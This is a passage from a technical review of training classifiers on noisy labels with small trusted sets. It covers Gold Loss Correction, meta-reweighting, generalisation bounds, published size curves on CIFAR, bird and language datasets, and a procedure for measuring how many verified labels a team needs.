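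3. Train a second network to predict the true class. For each noisy image, use the matrix to convert its prediction into probabilities for the recorded label, and compare those with the label. For trusted images, compare the prediction with the verified label directly.

For example, suppose 40% of cats are recorded as dogs and 40% of dogs as cats. If the second network gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the chance that its recorded label is "cat" is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. Even if the network gives "cat" a probability of 1, the chance that the recorded label is "dog" is still 40%.

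The second step is why the method needs fewer trusted labels. A recorded label is one random outcome, whereas the first network was trained on thousands of labels and can estimate the probability of each outcome. If every cat had the same 40% chance of a wrong label and the network had learned this exactly, a single trusted cat would give the whole row.

The saving is smaller when the noise depends on the input. In the earlier example, a sharp cat is always labelled correctly and a blurred one is labelled correctly 20% of the time. Even perfect predictions vary between images, with a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 0.49 for individual labels. A margin of error of 0.05 therefore takes 246 cats instead of 369.

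The method assumes that the image contains everything that links the true class to the recorded label. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this assumption holds when each image can belong to only one true class. The first network must also predict the recorded labels well, because averaging over more trusted images cannot correct a bias that all its predictions share.

A simpler alternative is to count only the network's most probable label for each trusted image. If every cat has a 60% chance of the label "cat", the most probable label is always "cat", and the estimated error rate is zero rather than 40%. Hendrycks and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind in matrices estimated by counting.

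The tests of Gold Loss Correction covered 11 noise strengths, from no corruption to complete corruption. The table gives the error on test images, averaged over these strengths. "Flipped" means that all mislabelled images from a given class get the same wrong label. The ordinary training in the comparison also used the trusted images, mixed in with the rest.

| Dataset and noise | Trusted share | Trusted images per class | Trusted images only | Ordinary training | Gold Loss Correction |
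|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 5% | 250 | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| | 10% | 500 | 31.3% | 31.9% | 6.9% |
| | 25% | 1,250 | 17.4% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 5% | 25 | 82.4% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| | 10% | 50 | 67.3% | 48.4% | 33.9% |
| | 25% | 125 | 52.2% | 45.4% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100, flipped | 5% | 25 | 82.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |
| | 10% | 50 | 67.3% | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| | 25% | 125 | 52.2% | 59.6% | 24.7% |

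With flipped labels on CIFAR-100, 25 trusted images per class gave most of the gain, and increasing that to 125 lowered the error by only another 2.4 points. With uniform noise, the same increase lowered it by 15.1 points. Some of that improvement probably comes from training directly on the extra trusted labels, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of a more precise matrix.

In another test, on CIFAR-100 with flipped labels and a 5% trusted share, replacing the estimated matrix with the true one improved the average error by only 0.96 points. Estimating the matrix by counting recorded labels, with 25 trusted images per class, would give a standard error of 0.098 at an error rate of 0.4. Either averaging probabilities gave a much more precise estimate than that, or an imprecise matrix did little harm to the final model.

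For uniform noise on CIFAR-10, trusted labels barely reduced the error. An older method that estimates the matrix from noisy data alone had an average error of 9.1%, compared with 9.0% for Gold Loss Correction with a 5% trusted share. Trusted labels helped far more when labels were flipped in a pattern that the older method failed to detect. Its error was then 38.6%, compared with 6.6% for Gold Loss Correction.

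The smallest trusted shares gave erratic results. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, a trusted share of 0.1% cut the average error with flipped labels from 51.0% to 19.4%. With uniform noise, ordinary training had an error of 25.5%, compared with 24.4% at a trusted share of 0.1%, 28.1% at 1% and 2.8% at 5%. The rise in error between 0.1% and 1% looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of the matrix.

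Hendrycks and colleagues also tested labels from a weak classifier that was 40% accurate on CIFAR-10. With 50 trusted images per class, Gold Loss Correction lowered the error only from 28.3% to 26.9%, although these labels satisfied the method's condition exactly. With 500 per class, it lowered the error from 25.9% to 19.2%.

In their comparison on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and a 5% trusted share, Gold Loss Correction had an average error of 9.0%, against 30.5% for the reweighting method of Ren and colleagues. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) compared the methods again, using the same network for each and 1,000 trusted images. With 40% uniform corruption on CIFAR-10, Gold Loss Correction reached 85.30% accuracy, the method of Ren and colleagues 83.76% and Meta-Weight-Net 86.52%. The much smaller gap between Gold Loss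 Correction and the method of Ren and colleagues suggests that much of the earlier difference came from the particular set-up.

On CIFAR-100, the 1,000 images provided only 10 per class, and Gold Loss Correction reached 49.00% accuracy, compared with 59.44% for Meta-Weight-Net. This gap is consistent with Gold Loss Correction having to estimate a matrix that grows with the number of classes, while Meta-Weight-Net estimates a curve that does not.

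### One model fixed in advance

The last calculation is about how far the error rate on the trusted set can be from the error rate on new data. For a model chosen without looking at the trusted set, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|trusted error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this inequality to labels held back for checking a classifier. Setting ε to 0.05 and the right-hand side to 5% gives m = 738. The trusted examples must be independent random draws from the data the model will be used on.

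Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so a team that roughly knows its error rate needs fewer labels. The standard-error formula gives 385 examples at an error rate of 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, and 139 at 10%.

Neither number applies to a model whose weights depend on the trusted set. If 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80%, each accuracy measured on 100 trusted images has a standard error of 4 points. If these errors were independent, selecting the model with the highest score would give one that appears about 90% accurate by chance.

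One remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once. With k candidates, the chance that at least one measured error is off by more than ε is at most k times as large, so the required number of examples is

m = ln(2k/0.05) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 1,659 examples for 100 candidates and 3,501 for a million. But reweighting involves far more candidates. Even if each of the 10,000 training images in the running example could only be kept or dropped, there would be 2^10,000 possible weightings, and the formula would give about 1.4 million trusted images.

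### Weights tuned on the trusted set

*Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examines how much the result changes when a single trusted example is replaced, instead of counting candidates. If no replacement can raise the expected loss on any example by more than 0.05, then the average gap between the trusted loss and the loss on new data is also at most 0.05. This works because a trusted example differs from a new one only in having influenced the weights, and replacing it shows how large that influence was.

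Let U be the number of times the method updates the weights and K the number of model updates it makes before each of them. For fixed K, the bound of Bao and colleagues grows roughly as

U^κ / m,

where κ is between 0 and 1 and depends on how smooth the loss is. More updates give the weights more opportunity to fit the trusted examples, and a larger trusted set reduces the influence of each one.

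The growth with K can be much faster, roughly as

(1 + ηγ)^(2K) / m,

where η is the model's learning rate and γ measures how quickly its gradient can change. If ηγ is 0.1, the numerator is 1.2 for one model update, 6.7 for ten and about 14,000 for fifty. For a convex training loss, the growth is only as K², and for a strongly convex one K stops mattering.

Nobody knows the constants for a real neural network, so a team cannot use these bounds to calculate how many trusted examples it needs. To illustrate how the bounds behave, we can set κ = 0.5, use a loss between 0 and 1, and choose the other constants to keep the arithmetic simple. The bound then becomes (2√U − 1)/m. The table gives the number of trusted examples needed to keep this at or below 0.05. For comparison, it also gives the number needed when choosing the best of U settings fixed beforehand, for which Bao and colleagues prove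 an average gap of at most √(ln U / (2m)).

| Weight updates, or settings to choose from | Tuning the weights by gradient | Choosing the best fixed setting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 380 | 922 |
| 10,000 | 3,980 | 1,843 |
| 1,000,000 | 39,980 | 2,764 |

The first column of results depends heavily on κ. At κ = 0.9, 10,000 updates would need about 88,000 trusted examples instead of 3,980. The sizes in both columns limit only the average gap over many possible trusted sets, which is a weaker guarantee than Hoeffding's 95%.

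Experiments by Bao and colleagues broadly agree with this pattern. They took 2,000 images of handwritten digits, gave half of them wrong labels and used 200 trusted images with correct labels to set a separate weight for each training image. When they updated the weights many times, with many model updates between weight updates, the loss on the trusted images kept falling while the loss on test images rose. With few updates, the weights fitted even the trusted images poorly. Choosing among random weightings did not overfit, but it left the loss on the trusted images higher than gradient-based tuning did.

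The proof for tuned weights requires a smooth, bounded loss and a step size for the weights that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the updates. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners don't usually choose step sizes this way. Their algorithm restarts the model from the same point after every weight update, whereas the methods of Ren and colleagues and of Shu and colleagues keep training the same model. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) extended the theory to methods that update the model and the weights continuously.

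*Meta Additive Model* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simpler model, which predicts by adding up one curve for each input variable. A small network sets the weights from the losses, as in Meta-Weight-Net, and the model makes one update for each weight update (K = 1). This removes the exponential growth, and the gap is at most proportional to U^C/m, with C below 1. The paper cites other bounds for bilevel methods that grow faster than U, so how much the bound worsens with longer training depends on the conditions each proof assumes.

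Their proof again requires shrinking step sizes, and it leaves out the penalty term that the model uses to select variables. In their experiments, the trusted set contained a fifth of all the data and was a third the size of the training set. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about very small trusted sets.

### Why experiments often needed fewer labels

A worst-case bound has to hold for the most difficult data and model that its conditions allow, so it can be much larger than the number of labels needed in practice. Kye and colleagues re-estimate the transition matrix at every training step from a fixed number of trusted images per class. Even if the network predicts the recorded labels perfectly, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 images per class to keep one entry of the matrix within 0.05 of its true value with 95% confidence. For CIFAR-100 that is 73,800 images, more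 than the entire training set. Yet they report that one image per class at each step was enough for comparable accuracy.

Part of the explanation is that Hoeffding's inequality allows each image's probability to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If all cat images have similar chances of a wrong label, a few of them give a good estimate of the average. The repeated estimates also use more than one image per class. In their main CIFAR experiments, Kye and colleagues drew these small batches from a pool of 1,000 trusted images, so errors at one step could partly cancel errors at another. Their result therefore doesn't show that a trusted set with one image per class would be enough.

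The bounds on tuned weights also allow for much worse behaviour than the reweighting update rule usually produces. The count of 2^10,000 weightings includes every possible selection of images, but the one-step method usually gives similar weights to two similar cat images with the same label, so it would not produce most of those selections.

The bounds are also stricter than reweighting requires. They limit the gap between the trusted loss and the loss on new data, while reweighting mainly needs to give correctly labelled images more weight than mislabelled ones. In the illustrative model above, reweighting with 100 trusted images gave 16% of the training images the wrong sign but still cut the noise rate from 40% to 11%. A trusted loss that is 0.05 too low does no harm if the ranking of the images stays the same.

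## What experiments found when the trusted set was made smaller or larger

The most reliable way to find out how many trusted labels a method needs is to train it with trusted sets of different sizes. Few researchers have done this, and the best-known curve of performance against set size dates from 2018.

### The 2018 size curve

Ren and colleagues changed 40% of CIFAR-10's labels to a single class, "cat", to imitate annotators who overlook objects and leave them marked as background. They then varied the size of the trusted set. With only 15 trusted images, or 1.5 per class, the one-step method's accuracy was about 2 points below its best level, and it stopped rising at about 100 images. Ordinary training followed by fine-tuning did much worse with 15 images but matched the one-step method at around 1,000.

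This curve gives rough values for all three minimums. Break-even lies below 15 images, because reweighting with 15 images already reached about 85%, compared with 59.54% for ordinary training. The saturation size is about 100 images. Reweighting beats fine-tuning from 15 images or fewer up to just under 1,000.

Their main comparison used 10 trusted images per class and averaged over five choices of the class that received the wrong labels:

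| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 trusted images | CIFAR-100, 1,000 trusted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no trusted images | 59.54% | 37.82% |
| The same, stopped early | 64.96% | 39.08% |
| Trusted images only | 15.90% | 8.06% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 82.82% | 54.23% |
| The same, stopped early before fine-tuning | 85.19% | 55.22% |
| Best fine-tuned baseline | 85.98% | 55.75% |
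| Reweighting | 86.73% | 59.30% |

A hundred images are nearly useless for training a network from scratch, but fine-tuning an already trained network on them raised its accuracy by 23 points. This much simpler method therefore achieved most of what reweighting did on CIFAR-10. The best fine-tuned baseline was only 0.75 points behind reweighting, and their 95% intervals overlap. However, Ren and colleagues gave that baseline the true share of correct labels in each recorded class, which a real team would not know. On CIFAR-100, reweighting had a clearer lead of 3.55 points.

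The same network reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10 when all the training labels were correct. Reweighting levelled off about 6 points below that, and adding trusted images beyond 100 did not close the gap. Ren and colleagues conclude that the trusted set acts more like a regulariser, which keeps the model from fitting noise, than like a source of training data. Fine-tuning does train on the trusted set, which would explain why it kept improving.

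The number 15 depends heavily on the type of noise. If 40% of the images in each of the nine non-cat classes of the running example were mislabeled "cat", 4,600 images would carry that label and only 1,000 of them would be cats, but the other 5,400 labels would all be right. A method would only have to learn that one label is unreliable, which probably takes far fewer trusted images than learning about ten.

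Unequal class sizes are a similarly simple problem. Ren and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten fours from nines, with 200 times as many nines as fours. The weights mainly had to correct that ratio, and with ten trusted images, five of each digit, the error rate rose by only about 2 percentage points.

### What random weights achieved

With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, reweighting with 1,000 trusted images reached 86.92% accuracy, compared with 67.97% for ordinary training. Random weights, which used no trusted images, reached 86.06%. Ren and colleagues generated these weights by drawing a number from a normal distribution for each image in a batch, replacing negative numbers with zero and dividing each result by the total.

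| Uniform noise, 40% | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.97% | 50.66% |
| Random weights | 86.06% | 58.01% |
| 1,000 trusted images only | 46.64% | 9.94% |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning | 78.66% | 54.52% |
| Random weights, then fine-tuning | 86.55% | 58.54% |
| Reweighting | 86.92% | 61.34% |

Random weighting gives about half the images in each batch a weight of zero and the rest unequal weights, so a batch of 100 has an effective sample size of about 32. Each image influences the model at irregular intervals and by a different amount each time, which makes its label harder to memorise. Under uniform noise, that is nearly enough on its own, because the right label is still by far the most common one for each class.

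Reweighting raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 19 points, but random weighting, which needs no trusted labels, gained 18 of them. The 1,000 trusted images added at most 0.86 points beyond that, or 0.37 points compared with using them to fine-tune the randomly weighted model. The learned weights may still have been informative and reached similar accuracy in a different way. But a team deciding whether to pay for 1,000 labels should count only the accuracy it can't gain without them.

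When all the wrong labels went to one class, random weights did far worse, reaching 69.51% on CIFAR-10, about 17 points below reweighting. On CIFAR-100 they were slightly worse than ordinary training. A dog in that experiment was labelled "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%, so preventing memorisation still left the model with strong evidence for the wrong class. The trusted labels therefore helped much more when the errors followed a pattern.

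Reweighting also helps less when the baseline is stronger. *Learning to Bootstrap for Combating Label Noise* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) reran the one-step method with 1,000 trusted images and reported each method's accuracy after its best pass through the data. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, ordinary training reached 83.3% and reweighting 86.6%, a gain of 3.3 points instead of 19. The network and training schedule also differed, so reporting the best pass may not explain the whole change.

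On photographs of skin lesions, with 640 trusted and 20,400 training images, reweighting gained 0.2 to 1.0 points at noise rates from 20% to 50%. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, was slightly better at all four noise rates without using any trusted labels.

### Two hundred species of bird

In *Data-driven Meta-set Based Fine-Grained Visual Classification*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2020) tested a harder problem with natural errors. They collected 18,388 images of 200 bird species from the web, about 92 per species. Some images showed a different species from the label, and others showed books or drawings. They used an expert-labelled benchmark for the trusted images.

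Their method selects and relabels images instead of only weighting them. In each batch it keeps the 65% of images with the lowest loss. A small network, trained with alignment scores much like those of the one-step method, then searches the rest for images of birds from the 200 species. The method gives the most promising 5% of them a new label and drops the others.

With four or fewer trusted images per species (at most 800 in total), the method failed to beat the baseline. With six or more (at least 1,200 in total), its accuracy was roughly stable. The baseline was probably the one used in the neighbouring tests, which drops the high-loss images and needs no trusted labels. It reached 75.89%, compared with 68.59% for ordinary training on all the web images, so the method might have beaten ordinary training with fewer than four images per species.

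Even with ten trusted images per species, accuracy was only 1.59 points above that baseline, at 77.48%. One likely reason is that few decisions depended on the trusted set. In a batch of 60 images, 21 count as high-loss, and relabelling 5% of those changes about one image. Adding ten unverified web images per species, from 80 to 90, raised accuracy more, by 1.85 points.

In these tests, the trusted images guided the selection and relabelling but, unlike in the main experiments, were not part of the classifier's training data. With a larger network, adding the 2,000 trusted images to the training data raised accuracy from 80.57% to 84.19%.

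The bird study needed more than fifty times as many trusted images as the 15 in the 2018 curve, mostly because it had 20 times as many classes. The numbers per class are much closer, at about 5 in the bird study and 1.5 in the 2018 curve. The trusted images' shares of the training data, about 5.4% and 0.03%, are further apart than the totals.

How well the model separates the classes may account for some of the rest. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse a very wide network with two classes. They assume that the gradients of two images from the same class always have a similarity above some positive number γ, and that images from different classes always have one below −γ. Early in training, the weights of correctly labelled images then rise to 1 and those of mislabelled images fall to 0. The step at which this is complete is

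T = 1 + 1/(mαηγ),

where m is the number of trusted examples, α is the step size for the weights and η is the learning rate. The trusted set's size affects only how long the sorting takes. Under this assumption a single trusted image would be enough, because its similarity to each training image would already give away that image's true class. Photographs of cats and lorries may come close to meeting the condition. Two species of sparrow probably don't, since two photographs of different species in the same pose can look more alike than two of the same species.

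The analysis also predicts that once the loss on the trusted set is close to zero, the signal that sets the weights fades, and mislabelled images can regain some weight. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues saw a slight drift of this kind on handwritten digits. A small trusted set is easier to fit, so the signal may fade sooner.

### Experiments since then

Most later papers keep the size of the trusted set fixed. Wang and colleagues cite seven earlier methods that use 1,000 trusted images by default on CIFAR-10. *Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) also gives the same 1,000 images to every method that needs a trusted set. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether 100 images would have been enough.

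In 2025, Wang and colleagues varied the size of the trusted set using a pretrained encoder, a network that had already learned to represent images. Label correction improved gradually as the trusted set grew, and it took about 1,500 to 3,000 trusted images to do as well as a validation set of noisy labels. The 2018 curve levelled off at 100 trusted images, but this was with a different method and with noise that changed labels to a single class, so it is not a general rule.

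Pretraining can greatly increase the accuracy reached with a fixed number of trusted labels. In *Enhanced Meta Label Correction for Coping with Label Corruption*, Taraday and Baskin pretrained their networks on unlabeled images, then used 1,000 trusted images to correct the noisy labels. At 90% uniform noise they reached 90.71% on CIFAR-10, while the older meta label correction method reached 67.9% without the same pretraining. On CIFAR-100, with ten trusted images per class, the two methods reached 54.04% and 14.2%. Taraday and Baskin also used the trusted images to choose the best version of the model.

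*Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2026) reports results with natural label errors on Food-101N, a set of web photographs in 101 categories with about 20% of the labels wrong. Its method adjusts the classifier's output for each training image, using the image's features and recorded label. With 3,824 trusted images, the method reached 86.24% accuracy, compared with 84.72% for Meta-Weight-Net and 81.67% for ordinary training. The gain over ordinary training is much smaller than in most tests with artificial noise, but the noise rate is also lower.

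Joining results from different methods into a single curve would be a mistake. For example, *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels* lists its own Clothing1M result, which used 14,000 trusted images, beside the older Meta-Weight-Net result, which used 7,000.

Work on language models has the same structure, but the trusted set often has fewer weights to determine. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) fine-tunes a Llama model with about a billion parameters on two groups of responses, those people preferred and those they rejected. Each group gets one weight, and the trusted set contains only preferred responses. Setting two weights should take far fewer trusted examples than setting a separate weight for every response. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) proves that ideal reweighting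 could recover the result of training on clean preferences, but the proof averages over the whole distribution of clean data, as if the trusted set were unlimited.

The table brings together the results for which the size and a baseline are known. "Ordinary" means ordinary training on the noisy labels.

| Study and data | Total | Per class | Share | Noise | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
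| Ren and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 1.5 | 0.03% | 40%, into one class | One-step reweighting | About 2 points below its best |
| The same | 100 | 10 | 0.2% | 40%, into one class | One-step reweighting | 86.73%; ordinary 59.54% |
| The same | 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 40%, uniform | One-step reweighting | 86.92%; random weights 86.06% |
| The same, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 10 | 2% | 40%, uniform | One-step reweighting | 61.34%; random weights 58.01% |
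| Zhang and colleagues, birds | 800 | 4 | 4.4% | Natural, web images | Selecting and relabelling | No gain over baseline |
| The same | 2,000 | 10 | 10.9% | Natural, web images | Selecting and relabelling | 77.48%; baseline 75.89% |
| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 40%, uniform | One-step reweighting | 86.6%; ordinary 83.3% |
| The same, skin lesions | 640 | 70 to 80 | 3.1% | 40%, uniform | One-step reweighting | 76.3%; ordinary 75.3% |
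| Taraday and Baskin, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 90%, uniform | Label correction, pretrained | 90.71%; ordinary 42.7% |
| *Variational Rectification Inference for Learning with Noisy Labels*, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 40%, input-dependent | Adjusting outputs | 90.60%; ordinary 77.00% |
| The same, Food-101N | 3,824 | 38 | 7% | About 20%, natural | Adjusting outputs | 86.24%; ordinary 81.67% |

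### Measuring a size curve

Because the results depend so much on the noise, the classes and the baseline, a team that can afford the computation should measure its own curve. It should do so with its own noisy labels. *Step-E* (2025) tests only on labels with human errors for this reason, noting that simple artificial flips are a coarse imitation of real mistakes. For the running example, a team might verify 1,400 randomly chosen images and proceed as follows:

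1. Set 1,000 of the verified images aside as a test set and use them for nothing else. The other 400 form the pool from which the trusted sets come.
2. Put the pool in random order. Take the first 25 images as the smallest trusted set, the first 50 as the next, then 100, 200 and all 400. Each set contains the smaller ones, so a change in accuracy between two sizes comes from the added images and not from a completely different sample.
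3. Train the reweighting method once with each set.
4. Fine-tune an ordinarily trained network on the same sets.
5. Train with random weights, which needs no trusted images, and fine-tune that network on the same sets too.
6. Shuffle the pool and repeat steps 2 to 5, at least five times in all.

The test set needs the most trusted labels, and it is hard to shrink. Suppose exactly one of two models is right on 10% of the test images. With 1,000 test images, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 1 point, so even a 2-point lead is barely detectable. In their work on skin lesions, Patil and colleagues set the weights with three images per class but also needed more images for evaluation, using another 15 per class to monitor the model. *qNBO* (2025), which tests bilevel optimisation on images of digits and clothing with half the training labels corrupted, uses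 5,000 clean images to set the weights and keeps a second validation set separate.

Reweighting takes most of the computation. Testing five sizes and five orders requires 25 reweighted training runs, each using about as much computation as three ordinary runs. Fine-tuning uses little by comparison, because it can start from the same trained network for every trusted set. Ren and colleagues trained for 60,000 to 80,000 steps and fine-tuned for another 5,000. A team short of computing time could begin with three sizes, such as 25, 100 and 400.

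All the baselines need to be trained as carefully as the reweighting method. In the 2018 experiment with one target class, stopping ordinary training early improved the result by 5.4 points. If a team uses verified images to decide when to stop, it should take them from the trusted set at each size, so that every method uses the same number of trusted labels.

For language models, a natural extra baseline is direct mixing, which trains on the noisy and trusted data together by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes this as a common strategy and argues that it can weaken the model's existing abilities because it treats every noisy example alike.

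### What the spread between draws shows

A team uses only one trusted set, so the average accuracy over many possible sets can be misleading. Suppose five random draws of 50 trusted images give accuracies of 76%, 74%, 73%, 71% and 66%, and ordinary training gives 70%. The average, 72%, is better than ordinary training. But the standard deviation is 3.8 points, so if the accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, about 30% of draws would do worse than ordinary training. Five draws of 200 images might give 80.5%, 79%, 78%, 77% and 75.5%. Their standard deviation is 1.9 points, and a draw below 70% would be very unlikely.

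A practical rule is to call a trusted set large enough if its average accuracy minus two standard deviations is still above the alternative's accuracy. Against an alternative at 70%, 50 images are too few (64.4%) and 200 are enough (74.2%). When the alternative also uses the trusted images, as fine-tuning does, the team should apply the rule to the difference between the two methods' accuracies in each draw. An unrepresentative trusted set will often hurt both methods, and subtracting removes that shared effect.

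Some of the spread comes from randomness in training, which can be measured by training the model several times on the same 50 images with different random seeds. The total spread is 3.8 points, so if training alone gives 1.5, the choice of images accounts for √(3.8² − 1.5²), or about 3.5 points. That part should roughly halve each time the trusted set quadruples. If most of the spread remains when the images stay the same, verifying more images won't reduce it much.

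Published reweighting results can vary widely between random splits of the data. Under uniform noise on CIFAR-100, with ten trusted images per class, the 95% margin over five splits was 2.06 points for reweighting and 0.52 for random weights followed by fine-tuning. The splits changed the noisy labels as well as the trusted images, so the trusted set may not be the only cause. Differences in code can matter just as much. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of what they call essentially the same reweighting method on CIFAR-100, and the accuracies differed by 4.6 points at 20% noise and 2.2 points at 40%.

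Two statistical limits apply to the measured spread. A standard deviation from five draws is itself imprecise, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times as large. With ten draws the range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Draws from a small pool also overlap, which makes them look more consistent than fresh samples would be. For a trusted set of m images from a pool of P, the spread due to sampling shrinks by a factor of roughly

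√(1 − m/P).

Two random sets of 200 from a pool of 400 share about 100 images, and the factor is 0.71. If sampling caused all of the measured 1.9-point spread, the spread for newly verified images would be about 2.7 points. At 400 images the factor is zero because every draw is the same set, so any remaining spread comes from training alone.

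## Reweighting, training on the trusted labels, or doing without them

A team that has verified the labels of 400 of the 10,000 images in the running example still has to decide how to use them. Putting the correct labels back into the dataset would fix about 160 mistakes and lower the noise rate from 40% to 38.4%, which hardly justifies the effort. To get more from the 400 labels, the team has to use them to improve how the model learns from the other 9,600 images, or train the model on them directly. The team might also have done almost as well without them.

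### Eight language datasets

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) compared these uses on eight English datasets. Four are for sorting texts (news stories, film reviews, business reviews and questions), two are for naming the relation between two things in a sentence, and two are for finding names. The training labels came from simple rules, such as one that marked a film review as positive if it contained a word like "beautiful". On the six text-sorting and relation datasets, a majority vote among the rules was right for between 55% and 81% of examples.

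Every method started from the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa-base, and the team ran each experiment five times. They compared five ways of learning from the noisy labels:

- plain fine-tuning on the noisy labels
- the one-step reweighting method of Ren and colleagues
- meta label correction, the method of Zheng and colleagues
- BOND, which trains the model further on its own predictions
- COSINE, which does the same with an added penalty that makes it more robust to noise.

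They first tested what happens without trusted labels. When trusted examples were used to choose the settings, including when to stop training, all five methods beat the rules that had produced the labels. When noisy examples were used instead, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with settings picked at random. Much of the benefit that earlier papers had credited to the methods therefore depended on using trusted labels to choose the settings.

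Next they varied the number of trusted labels from 5 to 50 per class. Five per class was usually enough to beat the rules, and the gains typically levelled off at about 30 per class, or about 200 sentences when the task was finding names. On film reviews, however, every method except reweighting kept improving as the trusted set grew.

In these tests no method trained directly on the trusted labels. Zhu and colleagues then did exactly that, ignoring the noisy data altogether, and compared the result with COSINE, one of the best methods. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried versions that train only a small number of parameters, such as LoRA and adapters, which add small trainable parts to a frozen model. With fewer than five trusted examples per class, COSINE was better, but direct fine-tuning soon caught up:

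| Task | Trusted labels at which direct fine-tuning did as well or better |
|---|---|
| Film reviews, business reviews, questions | 10 per class, with LoRA |
| News topics | 20 per class, with adapters but not with LoRA |
| Relations (two datasets) | Often 10 to 20 per class |
| Names, CoNLL-03 | 50 sentences, the smallest size tested |
| Names, OntoNotes | 400 sentences |

Even the 400 sentences for OntoNotes were only 0.3% of the noisy data that COSINE used. The comparison also favoured COSINE in one respect, because direct fine-tuning used fixed settings and always ran for 6,000 steps, so it needed no labels to choose its settings.

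In the last comparison, each model first learned from the noisy data and then trained for another 6,000 steps on the trusted examples. This second stage helped plain fine-tuning most. With as few as five trusted examples per class, two-stage plain fine-tuning did about as well as two-stage COSINE and two-stage reweighting, or better, on all eight datasets, and it took far less computation.

Reweighting gained less from the second stage, and its accuracy fell on two datasets. Zhu and colleagues suggest that little more could be gained from the trusted examples after they had been used to set the weights. With 50 trusted examples per class, using the noisy data before the trusted labels improved accuracy by less than 1% over the trusted labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

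The choice of trusted examples also mattered. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of trusted labels that agreed with the rules. Accuracy was highest when about half agreed and fell sharply when more than 70% did, probably because a label that confirms what the model has already learned cannot correct it. In the running example, 60% of randomly chosen labels would agree, which is close to the best mix. At a noise rate of 10%, 90% would agree, so it might be better to verify suspicious examples first. However, a sample chosen that way can't be used to estimate the noise rate or test the finished model.

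### Images and newer language models

These results depend on pretraining. Zhu and colleagues repeated the training on noisy labels with versions of RoBERTa pretrained on only 1 million or 10 million words, instead of 100 billion. The versions with less pretraining fitted the rules' mistakes faster than they learned the true classes, and they had trouble doing better than the rules. Early in training, the full version predicted the true labels better than the noisy ones, although it was trained only on the noisy ones. Its pretraining had made the pattern behind a class easier to learn than the list of words in a rule.

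An image network that starts from random parameters has no such knowledge. In Ren and colleagues' 2018 experiments, training on 100 trusted images alone was nearly useless. Training in two stages needed about 1,000 trusted images to match reweighting, compared with five per class in the language experiments. An image network that starts from a good pretrained encoder will probably behave more like RoBERTa, although Zhu and colleagues did not test images.

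RoBERTa dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards. Larger models learn more during pretraining, which should reduce the number of trusted examples that direct training needs. Zhu and colleagues cite an early sign of this, a language model that reached 85.9% on the news topics with four labelled examples in total. COSINE needed 20 to reach 84.21%.

But the noisy labels have also changed, which could have the opposite effect. Language models now often write them, and a language model's mistakes are likely to be more plausible than those of a rule that looks for the word "beautiful". A pretrained model may learn such mistakes as easily as the correct labels. If so, the first stage of training would do more harm and leave more for the second to correct. The 2023 experiments can't settle this because nearly all their noisy labels came from rules.

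### Setting the weights with noisy labels

If trusted labels add so little to reweighting, it may be possible to leave them out. In *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, Ghosh and Lan (2021) made only two changes to Meta-Weight-Net. They replaced its 1,000 trusted images with 1,000 images whose labels were as noisy as the rest, and they changed the loss on those images.

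The new loss is the mean absolute error. If the model gives class c a probability of p_c, the loss for the label c is 2(1 − p_c). The probabilities add up to 1, so adding this loss over all K possible labels always gives 2(K − 1), whatever the model predicts. A constant has a gradient of zero. Now suppose someone redraws a share η of the labels at random from all the classes. The average gradient on the noisy images is

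(1 − η) × (gradient with true labels) + (η/K) × (sum of the gradients for all K labels).

The second term is zero, which leaves the gradient that true labels would give, multiplied by 1 − η. So on average, every alignment score keeps its sign and shrinks in the same proportion. The usual loss, −log p_c, doesn't sum to a constant over the classes, so its second term remains and can change the gradient's direction. Mean absolute error makes deep networks hard to train, but here it is used only to train the small weighting network, and the classifier keeps the usual loss.

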